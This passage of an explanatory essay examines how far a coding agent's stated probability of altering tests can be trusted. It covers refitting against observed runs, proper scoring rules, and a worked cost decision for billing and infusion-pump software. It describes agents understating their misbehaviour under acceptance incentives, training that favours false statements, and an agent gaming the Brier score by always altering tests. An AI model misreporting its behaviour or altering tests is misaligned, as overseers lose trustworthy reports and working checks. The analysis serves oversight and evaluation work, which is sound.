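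The main reply to the argument is also to collect new paired data. Suppose the old line has an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.5, and the agent used to state 10 percent, which gave a forecast of 11 percent. After an update, the agent states 1 percent but acts as before, so the old line forecasts 3.6 percent. Once the engineer has observed enough new runs, raising the intercept to 0.2 brings the forecast back to 11 percent.

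Refitting works if all the statements have shifted by the same amount in log-odds, but not if they have all become "0 percent". The engineer has to refit for every version, since the incentive doesn't go away. Refitting is impossible for actions that nobody can observe before release, because they are too rare or no simulation is convincing. Those are the cases where a regulator would most want to rely on statements. A regulator could weaken the incentive by basing acceptance on observed actions and using the statements only to choose which situations to test.

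### What a scoring rule can reward

Another idea is to reward the model for accurate forecasts. The Brier score appears to suit this, because it favours honest forecasts. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q = p. A rule with this property is called *proper*.

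The guarantee covers only the score, not other rewards. Suppose the true probability is 5 percent and a model is accepted only if it states 1 percent or less. Stating 1 percent worsens the expected score by 0.04², or 0.0016. If training also rewards acceptance, and that reward exceeds 0.0016 on the same scale, training favours the false statement. The penalty is much smaller for rarer actions, and stating 0.01 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent worsens the expected score by less than a millionth. The log score gives a larger penalty, 0.041, for stating 1 percent instead of 5 percent, but a large enough reward outweighs that too.

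Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can change the outcome to match its forecast. If it takes an action with probability p, its best possible expected Brier score is p × (1 − p), which falls to zero, a perfect score, when it always or never takes the action. An agent that says it will alter every test, and does so, therefore gets a perfect score. The Brier score rewards predictability, so the engineer needs a separate reward for good behavior.

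### An invented decision

A company has fitted a line to its coding agent's ordinary repair jobs, with an intercept of −2.3 and a slope of 0.5. The agent says there is no chance it will alter the test in a new batch of jobs. The engineer treats this as 0.25 percent and gets a probability of 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent range from 0.12 to 2 percent. Because the range extends further above 0.5 percent than below it, the average probability is higher, about 0.65 percent, and this average determines the expected cost.

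Using the agent saves $10 per job. The company is considering it for three kinds of software, which differ in what an altered test would cost. The break-even probability is the saving divided by that cost.

| Software | Cost of an altered test | Break-even probability | Expected cost per job | Cost per job if the rate is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal sales charts | $200 | 5 percent | $1.30 | $4 |
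| Customer billing | $1,000 | 1 percent | $6.50 | $20 |
| Infusion pumps | $1,000,000 | 0.001 percent | $6,500 | $20,000 |

For the sales charts, the whole range is below the break-even point, so the company can use the agent without a more precise estimate of the probability. The range is far above the break-even point for the pumps. Even at 0.12 percent, the company would lose an average of $1,200 per job to save $10.

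Billing falls in between. The agent is worth using on average, but a company that treated the upper limit as the probability would reject it. The true rate could be above or below 1 percent, so it would make sense to start with a few hundred billing jobs, check them all and update the forecast.

The figures for the pumps are also the least trustworthy, because the fitted line comes from ordinary jobs and the agent may behave differently when lives are at stake. Testing the agent directly would take about 300,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to the break-even point. Adding a check that compares the test files before and after each job would be more practical. If the agent alters tests in 0.65 percent of jobs on average, the check would have to miss fewer than 1 in 650 altered tests for the agent to be worth using. The engineer can measure the check's miss rate by altering tests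 on purpose.
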